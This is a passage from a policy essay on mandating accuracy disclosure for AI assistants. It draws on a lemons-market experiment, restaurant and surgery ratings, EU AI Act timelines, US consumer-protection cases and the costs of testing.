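Providers can also choose what to measure. In the first section's example, assistant A's provider can truthfully advertise the higher accuracy, 76% against 72%. Assistant B abstains when unsure, so its provider can truthfully advertise that only 10% of B's answers are wrong, against 24% of A's. A user who sees one figure from each provider can't compare the two assistants. Because there are dozens of possible measures, few users would notice that A's provider left out its error rate, though a very suspicious user would ask why.

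The last obstacle is that many people are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information before receivers acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much senders withheld, so senders seem to have known that withholding would work.

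If users assume that a silent provider's assistant is average and worth $20, they will pay $20 for one worth $10, and providers whose assistants are worth $20 gain nothing by disclosing. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, this problem arose when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. A tenant who never learns whether an assistant's advice about a lease was right also lacks that feedback. According to a VoxEU column, policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A mandate is more direct because customers no longer have to interpret silence.

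### An experiment with lemons and labels

Erlei and colleagues tested how disclosure affects people choosing among AI systems. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each right decision earned 30 coins, and participants learned after every decision whether it was right.

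Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the paper's model and predictions use it as their accuracy.) Depending on the group, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers did not tell participants how many were lemons, and replaced all ten systems after every decision so that nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

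Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy as roughly 90% or 65%. Every good system had the higher label, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a poor assistant can do well on a benchmark. Another group, which faced nine lemons and one good system, also saw a rating of the data behind each system. This rating identified the good system with certainty.

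Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns an average of 16.5 coins per decision. The table shows how much more or less than this a person could expect to earn by delegating, calculated from the stated accuracies. The figures with labels are for a person who picks only systems with the high label. The last column shows how much the labels actually raised earnings over the ten decisions in a task.

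| Lemons among the ten systems | High-label systems that are lemons | Expected gain per decision, names only | Expected gain per decision, with labels | Actual effect of labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | +3.75 | +7.69 | +36.4 coins |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | −3.00 | +3.00 | +23.8 coins |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | −9.75 | −6.38 | +8.0 coins (not significant) |

With full information, the expected gain was 10.5 coins per decision. Five of the paper's seven predictions differ somewhat from the values implied by its stated accuracies, such as 4.5 instead of 3.75 and 12 instead of 10.5. These differences don't change whether delegating is worthwhile in any group.

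The labels led to about 1.2 more right decisions in ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. They almost entirely offset the doubling in the number of lemons. People with labels delegated about as many decisions as people without them, so their gains came from choosing better systems. With nine lemons, most systems with the high label were also lemons, and many people kept delegating even though the best policy was to ignore the AI systems altogether.

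Experience did little to make up for the missing information. People who saw only names delegated too rarely when there were few lemons and too often when there were many. Their estimates of the number of lemons did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions, even though they got immediate feedback on each one. Users of real assistants often get no feedback, so they would presumably learn even less.

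Full disclosure helped most, raising earnings by 91.4 coins per task compared with names only, equivalent to about three more right decisions in ten. Yet people delegated just 57.7% of decisions, although they could see which system was 90% accurate. Over the whole experiment, they earned about 147 coins less than the average of 810 they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this. Only 30 people were in this group, so the exact share of decisions delegated is uncertain.

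The lemons were also unrealistically bad. They were right 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half of the time. Real assistants differ less in accuracy, so labels would bring smaller gains.

The experiment also kept prices and sellers fixed. In a real market, a provider whose assistant had the low label would try to get the high one, perhaps by training on the test. With six lemons, once more than about 58% of them have the high label, people who delegate to a system with that label do worse than people who decide alone. But labels could also let good providers charge more and drive lemons out. The experiment could not show either effect. It is good evidence that people can use a simple, imperfect figure to choose an AI system, but little evidence of what providers would do if they had to publish one.

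### Restaurant grades and surgeons' scores

Some evidence of how sellers respond to disclosure mandates comes from other markets. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

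The finding about illness has not held up well. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had raised hospital admissions before the grades began. In a 2012 study, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grades could not help diners choose. He also found that in New York the result of one inspection hardly predicted the next, which meant a grade could mislead diners.

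Sellers can improve a score without improving the service. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the formula missed. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that operations shifted towards healthier patients and that outcomes got worse overall, especially for sicker patients.

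An AI assistant can select its questions in the same way. Assistant A could cut its error rate from 24% to 10% by declining the 20 questions on which it has only a 20% chance of being right. This helps users if errors are harmful. But if L is below 0.25, as it might be for a request to suggest a film, those answers were worth having, and users are worse off even though the published error rate is much lower.

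Sellers can also neglect whatever they don't have to publish. Susan Feng Lu found in 2012 that after American nursing homes had to report some quality measures, they improved on those measures but got worse on unreported ones. A mandate that covered only short factual questions might similarly draw effort away from long reports and summaries.

Erlei and colleagues think the wider research supports well-designed disclosure, but note that most of it concerns experience goods, which are relatively simple to regulate. The hospital figures are more worrying and closer to the case of legal and medical advice.

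### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the main law that requires providers to disclose accuracy. It sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and their providers must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions and sets out what they must contain.

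The instructions are for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a system in their work. The explanatory text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu urges providers to communicate expected performance to deployers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system would therefore receive the accuracy figures, but its loan applicants generally would not.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, if it is itself such a product, or if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. A general assistant such as ChatGPT does not become high-risk just because people ask it important questions. The list covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not a chatbot that tells a tenant whether a lease clause is enforceable. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for screening job applicants can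 become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to declare the system's accuracy.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI whose only purpose is user assistance or convenience. The table shows the dates that now apply.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
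|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Anyone with suitable software | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Declare accuracy, for listed high-risk uses | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Declare accuracy, for AI in regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

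General assistants fall under the first two duties, neither of which concerns reliability. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still had to start telling customers about their chatbots in August. Customers learn from this that the adviser is a machine, but not how often it is wrong.

Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. They must also give the authorities more detailed documents on request, but they don't have to publish an error rate for ordinary users.

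A high-risk system that goes on sale before the postponed compliance dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A provider could therefore sell the same hiring tool for years without declaring its accuracy.

The Act also doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Until an accuracy standard exists, providers will have considerable freedom to choose flattering figures.

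The European Union justified the delay by citing the missing standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Someone who wants stronger disclosure could make the same complaint, since the amendments did not settle what providers should measure.

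### American states and false accuracy claims

American state laws on AI transparency mostly cover subjects other than reliability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes developers of the most advanced models publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also addresses severe risks. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of the data used to train a generative AI system. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. None of these laws requires companies to publish how often an assistant gives wrong answers to everyday questions, such as one about a lease.

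American authorities can, however, punish a company for publishing a false figure, under general laws against deceiving consumers. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance, because its model was suited only to academic writing. The final order, issued that August, imposed no fine, but it bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers.

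A detector can do very well on the kind of text it was trained on and badly on everything else, so the difference between 98% and 53% could exist without anyone inventing results. An accuracy figure means little unless the seller says what kind of text the detector was tested on.

In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software at least four major hospitals in the state used to summarise patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and was not fined. If it advertises such a figure, the settlement requires it to explain what the figure means and how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor to support the figure.

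That figure would have been extremely hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on what counts as severe, which Pieces could define for itself.

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) cite an FTC case against DoNotPay, which had called its service the "world's first robot lawyer". They argue that companies compete less when customers can't judge quality.

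These cases make published figures more believable, which unravelling requires, but they also make publishing riskier than silence. A company that publishes no error rate can't be accused of lying about it, so a cautious lawyer might advise even an honest provider to say nothing. A mandate would remove the option of silence, and enforcement would then penalize providers that lie.

### A warning under every answer

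The only statement about reliability that most users see is a line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all displayed some version of it. The notice is true and costs providers little, but it is almost useless for choosing between assistants, because an assistant with a 2% error rate carries the same notice as one with a 10% rate.

A general notice also does little to help a user decide which answers to check. Assistant A in the first section gave 100 answers with the same stated confidence, and 24 were wrong. A user who takes the notice seriously and checks 20 answers at random will find about 5 of the errors. Assistant C gave the same answers but marked 20 of them as doubtful, and a user who checks those 20 will find 16 errors.

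Warning notices benefit providers, since the Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI relied partly on the company's warnings. A mandate that required only such a notice would protect companies more than users. It might also make useful warnings less effective, because people who see the same line every day probably stop reading it.

### What a useful mandate would require

A mandate would help users more if it required providers to report the error rate, abstention rate and calibration for each main subject, using a test that no provider had seen. Users need the abstention rate and separate results for each subject for the same reasons as in an audit. Calibration alone is not enough, because an assistant that gives 76% confidence for every answer and is right 76% of the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

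The table uses invented figures to show part of what a provider might have to publish. A regulator or comparison site could add the last column, which divides the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones. The result is the most harm a wrong answer can do, as a multiple of the benefit of a right one, for an average answer to still be worth having.

| Subject | Questions declined | Answers wrong | Right when it claims 90% confidence | Worth using if L is below |
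|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3% | 4% | 91% | 24 |
| Medicines | 20% | 6% | 88% | 16 |
| Housing law | 5% | 22% | 71% | 3.5 |

A tenant with a $3,000 deposit at stake would learn from the last row that the assistant is wrong on more than a fifth of housing questions and that its claims of 90% confidence on that subject are unreliable. An overall error rate might not have revealed either fact.

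Published error and abstention rates could also correct the mistake that makes careless assistants attractive. Users who miss most errors prefer assistant A to B, but these rates would show that B is better, even to someone who had never noticed an error.

A disclosure mandate would have to specify which version of an assistant to test. Providers can publish scores from an effort setting that most customers never get, so they should report separate scores for the free and paid versions as customers receive them. They should also disclose whether the assistant could search the web during the test, and the scores should expire when the provider changes the model. The test questions should resemble those people ordinarily ask.

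Where reliability figures appear probably matters as much as what they contain. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting short, understandable information beside the AI's advice, where people decide whether to rely on it, and using standard formats that make selective reporting harder. An assistant could recognise a question about housing and show its reliability figures for housing questions under the answer instead of the usual notice, since few people would look for them in a long technical document.

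The provider shouldn't mark its own test, for the reasons that apply to any audit.

### Cost, gaming and small providers

Testing costs are modest for a large company. A tester has to grade about 860 answers to estimate a 10% error rate to within two percentage points. At $20 an answer, testing ten subjects costs roughly $170,000 for each version, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of Claude's 245 million monthly users. Tests of this size are too small to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one, but they would reveal the 22% error rate in housing law.

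Frequent releases raise the cost of testing. A company that released four models in a year, each in a free and a paid version, would need eight tests and pay about $1.4 million. That is still small next to the cost of developing an advanced model. Time may be the harder problem, because a provider could not fairly publish new figures on the day of release unless the testers had already finished.

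The more serious objection is that providers could game the label. Unseen questions prevent a provider from training on the exact test, but it could still concentrate on the ten tested subjects, as the nursing homes concentrated on what was measured. To discourage this, the organisers could choose some subjects at random each year and announce them only after the test. A provider might also lower the 22% figure by making its assistant decline more housing questions. Users could see this happen, unlike the surgeons' patients, because the same label would show a higher abstention rate. It is less certain that they would understand the trade-off, since participants with full information in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues still misused it.

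The cost falls most heavily on small providers. For a company with 10,000 users, the same $170,000 is $17 a user, which is most of a month's subscription. Over time, a rule that large companies hardly notice could keep new rivals out of the market. Qian and colleagues find a related effect in an economic model where one company supplies a general AI model and two competing firms adapt it for their own customers. Policies that strengthen competition over quality always benefit consumers and raise the supplier's profit, but they lower the two firms' profits. This suggests that small companies building on OpenAI's or Google's models would have reason to oppose a mandate. However, the economic model doesn't include an accuracy label and has only one supplier, so it can't show whether a mandate would protect OpenAI or Google from each other.

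Disclosure can also help newcomers. An unknown company may need years to build a reputation for accuracy, but a good result on a mandatory test could give users a reason to try its assistant right away. Whether newcomers gain or lose overall depends largely on who pays for the testing. A levy proportional to revenue would let a small company afford the same test as Google.

Exempting small companies would be simpler, but it would leave out some of the least reliable sellers, such as anonymous resellers of AI models. The exemption may do less harm than it seems to, because if every well-known assistant carried the same label, users would notice much more easily when one was missing, and good small providers would have a reason to take the test voluntarily.
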